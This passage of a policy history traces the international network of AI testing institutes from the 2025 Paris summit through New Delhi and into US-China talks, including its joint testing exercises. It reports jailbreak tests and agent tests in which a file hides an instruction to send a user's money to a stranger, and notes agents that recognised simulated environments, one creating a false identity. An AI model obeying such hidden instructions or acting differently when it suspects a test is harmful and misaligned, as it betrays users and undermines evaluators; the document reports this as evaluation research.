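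Some observers had expected the two refusals to go together. Before the summit, Bradley told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new administration's interests, and that if the Americans declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Afterwards, Campos and Touzet interpreted Britain's refusal more generously, as a possible sign that it was willing to defend the legacy of Bletchley. The spokesperson's stated reasons fit that interpretation, because a government that only wanted to please Washington had no need to ask for more on security. But those reasons would also have been a convenient explanation for a decision made on other grounds.

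Britain, like the United States, refused to sign the statement, even though it had an active institute. The institute helped to lead the Network's latest testing exercise and was on the programme of the Sorbonne event the same morning that Vance spoke, but the statement still did not include testing or thresholds. A refusal to sign therefore does not show that a country left its testers at home, and an institute's presence in the city is not enough to strengthen a text. Britain's complaint about national security is the kind of point its institute might have raised, but the government did not say where the complaint came from.

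### What the absence changed

The US institute had expected to be busy in Paris. According to NIST's *Fact Sheet* (2024) on the launch of the Network, the institute would chair the Network as it prepared a roadmap for work up to the summit and beyond. Members hoped to share common principles at the summit for reducing the risks of synthetic content, and a broader joint testing exercise would follow the San Francisco pilot. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that the institutes would have to demonstrate progress on testing by the Paris summit.

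The Network did meet. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources calls this the Network's second meeting and says Australia attended, but does not mention who represented the United States or who chaired it. White House officials could have sat in, as Reuters' sources suggested. They could have stated American policy, but would probably have struggled to discuss why two institutes had scored the same answer differently.

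The testing exercise also went ahead. Singapore and Japan released the results during the summit, and Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced them at a panel on 10 February. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, in *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), explains that the testers wanted to know whether models' safeguards, which developers mostly build and test in English, hold up in other languages. They tested in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and covered five categories of harm, including violent crime and attempts to "jailbreak" a model, or talk it out of its safety rules. According to slides from the Korea AI Safety Institute, the models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and the difficulties included imperfect translations, inherently subjective grading and the limits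 of automated grading.

The Australian department's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists every founding member except the United States as a participant in the exercise. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part. The US institute had helped to lead the pilot three months earlier, and the Korean slides show the United States among four lead countries for joint testing in November 2024.

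For the technical track, this gap probably matters more than the cancelled trips, because nine members compared methods without the chair. Testers can run prompts through a model from their own office, so a travel ban would not have kept them out of the exercise. The institute may have withdrawn after the inauguration, lacked the staff, or considered safeguards in other languages a low priority.

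Leaving institute staff out of the delegation may also have reduced confidence in the United States. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford policy fellow, told Stanford HAI that people at the side events were asking whether the United States would keep its leading position among the institutes. A few American testers there might have reassured their counterparts. But people had other reasons for doubt, including the US institute's lack of a director, and Vance's speech would have unsettled them anyway.

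Sending American testers to Paris on 9 February would almost certainly not have changed the safety paragraph of the political statement. That paragraph was complete a week before Reuters reported the cancellations, and the United States then refused to sign the statement. The testers might have had some influence in January by commenting from Washington on drafts, but it is not public which American officials saw those drafts. If anyone cut the institute out of that work, that could have mattered more than its absence from the summit, and nobody outside government would have noticed.

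### Why the staff stayed at home

The cancelled trips have four plausible explanations, and each predicts something different about who else would be missing and what would happen later.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The White House deliberately demoted safety | The cancellations single out the institute, which later loses its testing work |
| The government had just changed | Other offices in the same departments also lose their places, and testers travel again once new leaders have settled in |
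| The delegation was small | Few specialists of any kind travel, whatever their subject |
| The summit had little technical business | Other countries also leave their testers at home |

Vance's speech is the best evidence that the administration meant to demote the institute. He opened by setting safety aside, so the administration had an obvious motive to leave behind an institute with "safety" in its name. But the cancellations also covered Homeland Security and other Commerce officials, and the administration kept the institute's role in testing when it renamed the institute in June.

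The change of government fits those facts better. It accounts for the cancellations across two departments, and Reuters' sources preferred this explanation, although people close to the planning had reason to make the decision look routine. One weakness is that the White House science office, under the same new administration, still sent two officials.

It is hard to tell whether the delegation was small. The spokesperson named Parker and Krishnan without saying they were the only officials going with Vance, and a vice president's party usually includes many people who don't appear in press reports. Even if places were limited, someone still had to decide who would fill them.

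A lack of technical business is the weakest explanation for the absence of institute staff from the US delegation. Testers had little to do in the main programme and almost nothing to check in the statement, but the Network met, Singapore presented test results, and an official side event was devoted to the institutes. As the Network's chair, the United States had more technical business in Paris than most countries.

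The most likely explanation combines two of these. The change of government probably caused the cancellations, and low regard for the institute's subject probably explains why nobody made an exception for the one or two people who could have chaired the Network's meeting. If so, the White House left its testers out because it gave their attendance little priority, not because it set out to exclude them. Later summits should make the two causes easier to tell apart, because the low priority may outlast the transition. By the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the administration had been in office for over a year, so the handover could no longer explain an absence.

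## Vancouver to Seoul, 2025–2026: technical cooperation outside the summits

The Network's technical work continued after the Paris summit. Over the next 17 months its members published tests of AI agents, agreed on a list of principles for evaluations and wrote their first guide for other testers. They met beside machine learning conferences in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul. The United States was back by the Vancouver meeting and hosted the one in San Diego, but it did not resume a leading role in the joint testing exercises. By 2026 the members were writing mostly about how to measure AI models and very little about what level of risk should worry a government.

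### Three joint testing exercises

The Network published three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's part in them and found no further exercises up to October 2026.

| | Pilot | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
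| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Unnamed |
| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension, general knowledge | Harmful requests in five categories; cybersecurity tasks | 156 fraud and data-leak tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Languages | 14 (general knowledge) | 10 (harmful requests) | 9 (fraud and data leaks) |
| Members named | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| US role | Joint leader | Possibly comments on the cybersecurity analysis | None recorded |

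In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model from Meta on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions used to compare models. The US institute ran the general-knowledge questions, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Singapore has its own testing software, Moonshot, and Britain has Inspect. The Korea AI Safety Institute concluded from the pilot that institutes needed to align their methods. A score can fall because one program words a question differently or fails to recognise a correct answer, and someone who sees only the score can't tell whether the software or the model caused the drop.

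*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the multilingual part of the second exercise. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and Singapore tested both models on them. Another AI model graded each answer, and then human annotators did too. By the human grades, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The testers did not reveal which was which. Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in the best of the other languages.

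The AI judge disagreed with the human graders more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, and almost 19% of the time in Japanese. It often gave answers too much credit for including a warning. In one prompt, a user has a lock of a named man's hair and asks whether he can use it for a DNA test. The judge accepted the model's answer because it suggested consulting a lawyer, but the human grader rejected it because it also explained what condition the hair had to be in.

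Two institutes could sometimes grade the same answer differently and both be right, because the right grade depended on the country. Canada's testers, who graded the Cantonese answers, found that a prompt about copyright in *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. In Britain it still has years left.

The official participant lists do not include the United States. Adan and colleagues record American "input" on the cybersecurity analysis, but they rate the evidence for it as low. The US institute may therefore have kept a small role in the work while its staff missed the Paris summit, though it no longer led or ran any of the tests.

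### Testing agents, and what the settings did to the scores

The third exercise covered agents, AI systems that plan their own steps and use tools to carry them out. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which tested two models with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal, and the agent was supposed to refuse them. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The testers also included ordinary tasks in which an agent might accidentally reveal a password.

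Averaged across languages, one model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. The best result in any language was lower than the result for the weakest category in the second exercise, although the two exercises used different models and tasks. An agent failed a task if it did something dangerous, but also if it refused an innocent request or tried to carry one out and couldn't. In English, the agents tried and failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks.

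Canada's testers found a misleading result of this kind in Farsi. Both models seemed to resist hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the testers attributed this to the models being less able to follow the instructions in Farsi. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved. A minister who saw only the pass rates would have concluded that the models were safer in Farsi.

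Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which the testers varied one setting at a time to see how the scores changed. Three members ran these tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two models, E and F, 79 capture-the-flag tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected the scores more than any setting did. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded 67.5% of the time on Intercode and 10.5% of the time on Cybench.

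Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had the clearest effect of the settings. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E tried more than twice as many different actions on Intercode, but its score fell by about 39%. Model F's score changed much less, possibly because its other settings already limited the randomness. The list of key findings at the end of the report reverses the two models, so an official who read only that list would think Model F was the more affected.

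Most of the other changes made little difference:

- **Token limit.** Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Model E often reached the limit, but it spent many of its tokens repeating plans that had already failed.
- **Tools.** When the testers took away a tool, the agents usually found another way to do the same thing. Their success rates fell slightly and they used many more tokens.
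- **Prompts.** Asking the models to reason step by step had no significant effect.
- **Number of attempts.** The uncertainty in the scores shrank over the first five attempts at each task and then levelled off.

Seah and colleagues warned that a more capable model might behave differently, and their warning about tokens proved correct. When the UK institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated network attack nine months later, the model was still improving at 100 million tokens. An institute that had adopted a standard limit of 2.5 million tokens would have underestimated the model.

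Chance and faulty tasks also affected the scores. On about half of the Intercode tasks, the same model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. One task told the agents to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. Searches for error messages found possible faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. The tasks were still solvable, but the scores may understate both models' abilities.

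### Who ran the tests

According to Adan and colleagues, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the answers. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and Kenya had no recorded access to the models. Canada did translation, grading and analysis in both later exercises but is not recorded as running a model in either. Adan and colleagues caution that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise.

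This division of labour matters in a negotiation because a government whose institute ran a test can rerun it if another delegation disputes the result, while one whose institute translated the questions has to ask someone else. The AI judges used for grading were also least reliable in some of the languages whose speakers had the least control over them. In the third exercise, they disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

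The US institute has its own staff and software for running tests, and the cybersecurity testers in the third exercise used its version of Cybench. But the United States is not among the nine members named in the report, although the Japan AI Safety Institute refers to ten participating countries without naming them. US staff could read the published results but missed the months of discussion in which the others decided what counted as a failure and found out which of their own tasks were broken.

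### Vancouver and San Diego: a new name and a new coordinator

The Network's directors met in Vancouver in July 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists representatives from eight other members, including the United States. Kenya is not on the list, although the Network published the agent tests, which included Kenya's tasks, to inform the discussions in Vancouver. Australia and Canada also published a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content, one of the three subjects the members had chosen in San Francisco.

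The American presence fits the view that the change of government was the main reason for the cancelled trips to Paris. Five months later the institute had a new name and written duties, and the United States was taking part again. The Australian list names countries, not offices, so it doesn't prove that the American representatives came from the institute. The San Diego meeting in December 2025 is better evidence, because the institute itself hosted it, alongside the NeurIPS conference.

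In San Diego the members confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the changes to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and argues that trust in AI is vital to its adoption. It doesn't explain why "safety" was dropped. Britain and the United States had both removed the word from their institutes' names earlier that year. The Network's new name probably made membership easier to defend in Washington, but no member has said publicly that the Americans asked for it.

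In its February 2026 statement promising advocacy for American interests, NIST also tied the US institute's participation in the Network to Lutnick's instructions and to America's AI Action Plan. The aim was to further technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other governments presumably also expect their specialists to serve national interests, even if they say so less bluntly.

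NIST wrote that the consensus reached in San Diego reflected much of its own work, including a draft guide to automated benchmark tests that it had just released for public comment. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) supports this account, describing the draft as the most notable of the publications on which the Network's guidance builds. The United States thus influenced the Network's text more visibly by writing an early draft than it influenced the Paris statement by sending its vice president.

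### Eight points of agreement and five open questions

The members published the results of their San Diego meeting on 13 February 2026, shortly before they met again at the summit in New Delhi. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight areas of consensus.

| Area | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|
| Clear objectives | Decide what an evaluation is for before developing or running it |
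| Transparency and reproducibility | Explain methods and choices so that others can repeat the work |
| Suitable settings | Decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary performance, and set up the test accordingly |
| Quality assurance | Look for faults, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short |
| Separate reporting | Describe each evaluation, and the elicitation behind it, on its own |
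| Readable findings | Make the main results clear to people who are not specialists |
| Validity | Report uncertainty and test under realistic conditions |
| Languages and cultures | Consider whether performance and safeguards hold up elsewhere |

These principles are uncontroversial, and a good laboratory scientist would recognise most of them, but the joint exercises had shown how easily even experienced testers fail to follow them. The misnamed file got past the quality checks, and the reversed finding appeared in the part of the report that non-specialists are most likely to read. Separate reporting would also help negotiators, because a single "safety score" for an agent can combine tests it passes by refusing a task with tests it passes by completing one.

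The members had not settled five harder questions. Four were what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, how much information they should share, how flexible a standard report template should be, and how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and safeguards, when most methods test only the model. The fifth was whether evaluations should use "risk models", meaning theories of how the thing being measured could lead to harm in the real world. For example, a tester might measure how well a model writes phishing emails on the theory that better emails would lead more employees to give away their passwords. Without such a theory, a government can tell from a high score that the model is good at a task, but not why that should concern it.

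By July 2026, members had answered three of the questions in separate papers. Singapore's institute recommended testing whole systems in realistic environments and measuring how a system reaches its result as well as the result. Canada's institute argued for as much transparency as possible, except for details such as chemical-weapons test data or successful jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators to begin by asking which decision their work would inform and what result would change that decision. The UK institute's account of this work lists no paper on report templates or risk models.

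### Seoul: the first best practice document

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, in time for its July 2026 meeting in Seoul, again held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. The document is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models for governments and businesses). It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers, and assumes that the evaluator will use existing tests.

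The members advise evaluators to define exactly what they want to measure, then check that a benchmark measures it. The questions should be neither too easy nor too hard to tell models apart. Evaluators should also consider whether the questions might have been in the model's training data, which would make its score misleadingly high.

The most detailed advice concerns elicitation. An evaluator who keeps rewording the prompts until the score goes up may end up with prompts that work only on those questions. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into separate sets. With a benchmark of 100 questions, an evaluator might read the answers to five closely, use another 70 to improve the prompts and settings, and keep the last 25 unseen until the final test. Such a small final set makes the result less precise. If the model gets 60% of the 25 questions right, chance alone leaves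 an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way. The guidance presents the proportions as a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in each set matters more than its share of the total.

The members also distinguish between getting answers from a model and grading them. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way, but they may prompt the models differently when the aim is to find the best each can do, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. Two governments with conflicting scores could first check whether they graded the answers alike, and then whether they were both looking for the model's best performance, before debating what the model can do.

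Once the test is running, evaluators should start with small trials, keep full logs, record whether the model's safeguards were on, and compare a sample of the AI judge's grades with human ones. They should also look for signs that the model has cheated, perhaps by finding the answers online, or has recognised that it is being tested. In the earlier exercise, at least seven of the agents' English transcripts showed awareness that the environment was simulated. In one, a model created a false identity and then remarked on the importance of using simulations responsibly.

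*Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, human uplift studies or the interpretation of results. A government therefore could not use it to work out how to run the simulated network attack on which the UK institute tested Mythos Preview, or what to conclude from three successes in ten attempts.

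### Cooperation without summits, or without policy?

This history can be read as showing that specialists cooperate well without summits. The American absence from Paris did not split the Network, and within a year all ten members had endorsed a common list of principles. Conferences suit testers better than summits in some ways, since the researchers they want to consult are already there. Summits still provided deadlines. The first summary of the second exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), is marked "Paris" and dated 11–12 February 2025, the week of the summit there, and the list of principles came out just before the New Delhi summit. But the agent tests and the best practice document were ready for conferences instead, so any fixed date seems to work as a deadline.

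The work may have survived because the members dropped the questions on which their governments disagreed. In San Francisco they had made risk assessment one of their three priorities and issued a joint statement on it. Fifteen months later they could not agree on whether an evaluation needs a theory of harm. The new name omits the word "safety", and the first guidance document does not cover how to interpret the results. The joint exercises also seem to have stopped after July 2025, which suggests that the members found it easier to agree on testing methods than to continue the joint tests.

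The members gave up less than this reading suggests, though it is partly right. The exercises were about method from the beginning. Vij and colleagues wrote that test results were not their main focus, and *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim of the agent tests as better methods, not a ranking of models. The testers also kept some or all of the models anonymous in their results, so no minister could have used them to restrict a particular product. The guidance may be narrow simply because the members expect new evaluators to begin with automated tests, and they plan to turn to agents next.

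The United States might not have left over the subject of risk alone. Lutnick had objected to regulation, not to tests of dangerous capabilities, and a joint test of whether models help with cyber-attacks need not lead to new rules. The Network could probably have kept more of its work on risk without losing its American member if it had not addressed what governments should do about the results.

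Somebody has to decide when a capability is too dangerous, but the technical track does not. At the 2024 Seoul summit, ministers agreed that some capabilities were too dangerous without safeguards and left specialists to work out the thresholds. When the specialists met in Seoul two years later, their guidance left the interpretation of results to others.

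## New Delhi, February 2026: a US delegation promoting AI exports

India hosted the next AI summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. More than a year after the change of government, the White House again named no one from the US institute to its delegation. But it included one of the institute's projects in a package meant to help American companies sell AI abroad.

The summit was a good place to promote exports. Brookings researchers who attended called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference" in *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), and reported that India had opened it to 300,000 people. Delegates came from over 100 countries, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and panels discussed how to get more AI into finance, healthcare and agriculture.

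### The delegation and its message

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, led the US delegation. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) also names Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and Ambassador Sergio Gor. The Commerce Department was back at a senior level, after its officials' trips to Paris had reportedly been cancelled.

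In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that governance must be local to serve the needs of particular people. He also said that international forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance maintain an atmosphere of fear, and that a focus on safety and "speculative risks" entrenches established companies and isolates developing countries.

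The argument about established companies has some force against regulation, because a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one. It is much weaker against the institutes' work, because voluntary tests of a few frontier models cost a start-up in Nairobi nothing.

Kratsios favoured regulating AI by sector and by use. He named a lack of public trust and uncertainty about regulation as the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States. Trust was also his reason for mentioning the institute's work in the speech.

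### Sovereignty through American technology

The delegation promoted the American "stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI system. Many governments at the summit wanted "AI sovereignty", or control over the AI they depend on. Kratsios told them that no country could realistically build everything itself. He defined real sovereignty as owning and using the best available technology to benefit one's own people. He said American companies could build infrastructure that the buyer would own, with sensitive data kept inside its borders.

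The White House had set up the American AI Exports Program before the summit, and Kratsios announced several additions to it. Under a National Champions Initiative, the Commerce Department would include partner countries' leading AI companies in the export packages. A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help public services use AI. The Treasury would start a fund at the World Bank, and the Export-Import Bank and other agencies would offer further financing. The last item Kratsios announced was the US institute's AI Agent Standards Initiative.

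Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) had predicted much of this four days before the speech, in *US Delegation Heads to India AI Summit Intent on 'Domination'*. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which campaigns for democratic values in AI policy, and they complained that the United States now treated its allies as customers. They expected countries to respond to American dominance by investing in their own technology. Kratsios seems to have anticipated the complaint, since he presented American products as a route to independence and promised not to pursue vendor lock-in. But a country that owns its data centre can still depend on one company if its software works only with that company's products. Technical standards affect how easily it can switch suppliers.

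### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

The US institute launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February, three days before the speech. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives the initiative's aims, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the work under each of the initiative's three parts.

| Part | Planned work |
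|---|---|
| Industry-led standards | Hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and write voluntary guidelines; maintain American leadership in international standards bodies |
| Open protocols | Find and reduce barriers to agents working with one another and with other software; fund open-source projects through the National Science Foundation |
| Research | Study how agents can prove their identity; develop security evaluations that inform protocols and help consumers to compare products |

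Suppose an Indian hospital buys an American agent to book appointments. The hospital's records system has to verify which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent is acting for, and which records it may open. The agent and the system also need a common format for requests. Without shared standards, the hospital must pay for a custom connection or buy both products from the same supplier. The hospital also needs some assurance that the agent will not follow instructions a stranger has hidden in an email, an attack the Network had included in its tests of agents the year before.

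A standards project belonged in an export package because customers are more likely to buy agents that they trust and can connect to what they already own. The White House made that link, while neither of NIST's pages mentions the export programme or India. NIST had already invited proposals on agent security in January, according to FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), so the White House probably adopted work that was already under way, although the launch date was convenient. NIST shared the commercial aim, since it wrote of "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

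FDD, a Washington research institute that works on national security, saw competition with China as a further motive. Its analysts wrote that NIST wanted standards suitable for international technical bodies, which Chinese organisations often dominate. A company whose design becomes the standard has a head start, because its competitors have to change their products to match.

That ambition is in tension with Kratsios's promise that America would work with local technologies "rather than imposing global standards". The two are formally compatible because no government has to adopt the institute's guidelines, but a voluntary standard is hard to avoid once most products follow it. The work on open protocols could address Hickok and Rotenberg's concern about dependence if it let the hospital replace its American agent with an Indian one, but standards written around American products would increase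 that dependence.

In Paris, Vance had set safety aside, and the institute's work was not visible in the American message. In New Delhi, the head of the delegation announced one of the institute's projects himself. He did not need its staff there, because announcing a project takes far less technical knowledge than defending a test result or checking a definition.

The delegation used only part of the institute's work. None of the initiative's three parts deals with whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and Kratsios presented no test results on that question. An administration can value its testers' help in making products trustworthy while keeping their work on dangerous capabilities out of its diplomacy.

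### Who represented the institutes

It is unclear whether any of the US institute's staff were in New Delhi. The White House named four senior people, and no full list of the delegation seems to be public. The best evidence that staff attended is NIST's promise that the institute would promote American interests in the Network's discussions there. But that was a plan, and specialists could have joined the discussions by video or left them to colleagues from other offices.

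The Network's own meeting is just as poorly documented. The UK AI Security Institute announced beforehand that members would compare lessons, try out their approaches on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. There seems to be no public account of the meeting, so it is unclear who came, what they agreed or whether it went ahead as planned. The best practice document that members completed in July does not answer these questions, because Britain had already promised more detailed guidance before the meeting.

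The British delegation resembled the American one. Deputy prime minister David Lammy and AI minister Kanishka Narayan led it, and they brought AI companies and universities, according to the UK government's *UK showcase demonstrates AI leadership and partnership with India*. The government's press release *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026) concentrates on growth, public services and investment. Lammy mentioned "robust and fair safety standards", but the press release does not mention the UK institute, even though Britain was coordinating the Network that year.

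The UK institute's work still featured in New Delhi. techUK reported that a collaboration between the institute and ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, was announced at a session with Narayan. It will study agents, generated speech and how people interact with them. Two governments with quite different views of AI safety thus gave ministers or senior officials the most prominent roles and presented their institutes' work alongside commercial business. The lack of testers among the four named Americans is therefore weak evidence of hostility to testing.

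Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, spoke about AI testing in a session on 20 February. She compared rules for AI with the required distance between aircraft at a runway, which aviation authorities set only after research, tests and simulations. According to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she also argued that small states cannot dictate rules for AI made elsewhere, so they need to cooperate on standards that work across borders. She wanted better testing tools within a year. The listed speakers included another minister and the head of the OECD, but nobody from an AI safety institute.

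Singapore's institute had run tests in all three of the Network's joint exercises, and the country's minister could explain why a government should test before it makes a rule. A well-briefed minister can make that general case without a specialist present, but would need one in a dispute about how to grade a particular answer.

AI Safety Connect, which organised that session, also held a day of meetings for about 250 people from governments, companies and universities, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi*. Bengio presented the new edition of the International AI Safety Report in the city. Brookings wrote that civil society groups' discussions of evaluation mostly showed how hard it is to test new capabilities once models score near the top of existing benchmarks. As in Paris, a tester would have had plenty to do outside the main programme.

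Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led a Chinese delegation that was smaller than the one sent to Paris. IAPS suggested that one reason may have been the Chinese New Year holiday, which fell in the same week.

### A declaration the United States could endorse

The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did every other member of the Network. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Earlier reports give lower totals because some countries joined late. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit.

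Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They recognise the importance of security in AI systems, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policy frameworks. They also welcome a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices.

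Those benchmarks are the closest the declaration comes to testing. It does not use the word "safety" or refer to frontier AI. The signatories take note of an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", but that is a body for sharing research capacity and is unrelated to the testers' Network.

In New Delhi, AI companies separately promised to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to improve evaluations in different languages and contexts. IAPS considered these promises a retreat from the companies' commitments in Seoul, and added that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised there. The promise on languages, though, covers a subject the institutes had experience with from their joint tests.

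Brookings pointed to the text's voluntary and non-binding character to explain why Washington endorsed it after refusing the one in Paris. It suggested that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the short document. But the Paris statement was not binding either, so this can only be part of the explanation.

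The declaration's choice of subjects probably mattered too. Of the subjects that had reportedly put the Americans off in Paris, the New Delhi text mentions only the environment, in a passage about AI's demands on energy and natural resources. It also twice promises respect for national sovereignty or national laws. Because the declaration creates no authority over anyone, the US government could endorse it without contradicting Kratsios's rejection of global governance.

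As in Paris, negotiators had settled the wording on security before the delegations arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft circulated to member states on 10 February, has the same two paragraphs. Apart from the list of endorsers, the final text differs from the draft only in small language corrections. Whether the US institute commented on earlier drafts is not public.

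Britain's endorsement is harder to reconcile with its position in Paris, where it complained that the statement did not sufficiently address national security. The New Delhi signatories say only that it remains important to better understand "potential security aspects". Britain may have judged that a declaration about spreading the benefits of AI did not need more on security. It may also have found it easier to refuse in Paris because the United States was refusing too.

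## Washington and Beijing, 2024–2026: talks about testing and who conducts them

Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi but did not rule out talks between two governments. Three months later the Trump administration was discussing AI risks with China, which had no part in the Network or in the testing agreement that preceded it. By November 2026 Washington and Beijing had agreed to set up a way to warn each other about serious AI incidents, and the Americans expected the two sides to compare how they test models. Both tasks call for evaluators, but the people known to have conducted the talks were diplomats and officials who work on technology policy, economics and trade.

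### Geneva, May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, in November 2023 that experts from their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI. The meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. An American official described it beforehand as "an exchange of views on the technical risks of AI" with no particular deliverables, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*.

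Neither government is known to have sent an evaluator to the talks. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) names Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, as leaders of the American delegation. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The US institute is part of Commerce, so one of its staff could have been there, but the statement does not mention the institute.

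According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), the Chinese chair was Yang Tao, head of the ministry's department for North America and Oceania. A regional diplomat therefore faced two specialists in technology policy. But Yang's delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services in China. On paper, it had at least as much access to technical knowledge as the American delegation.

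American participants later complained about the Chinese side's attitude. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to American export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). In an interview with WVIA, Center called his counterparts professional and courteous but said they had sought geopolitical advantage (*How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit*, 2026). He did not complain that they lacked technical experts. In their governments' public accounts, the Americans objected to China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese to American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, 2024).

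Whether evaluators would have helped depends on why the Chinese called the risks academic. If they sincerely doubted that models could do much harm, a demonstration like the one at Bletchley might have impressed them. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered some evidence that the doubt was sincere when he told the Los Angeles Times that China regarded extreme risks as abstract and less relevant to its own use of AI. But he also said the Chinese see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A successful demonstration would not have removed that suspicion, and might have deepened it by showing how far ahead the Americans were.

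American and Chinese specialists had a more detailed discussion in Thailand at about the same time as the Geneva talks. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes an unofficial meeting of experts with close ties to their governments. Such "Track 2" talks let people explore a problem without committing their states to anything. They can prepare an agreement, but someone in government still has to take up the results.

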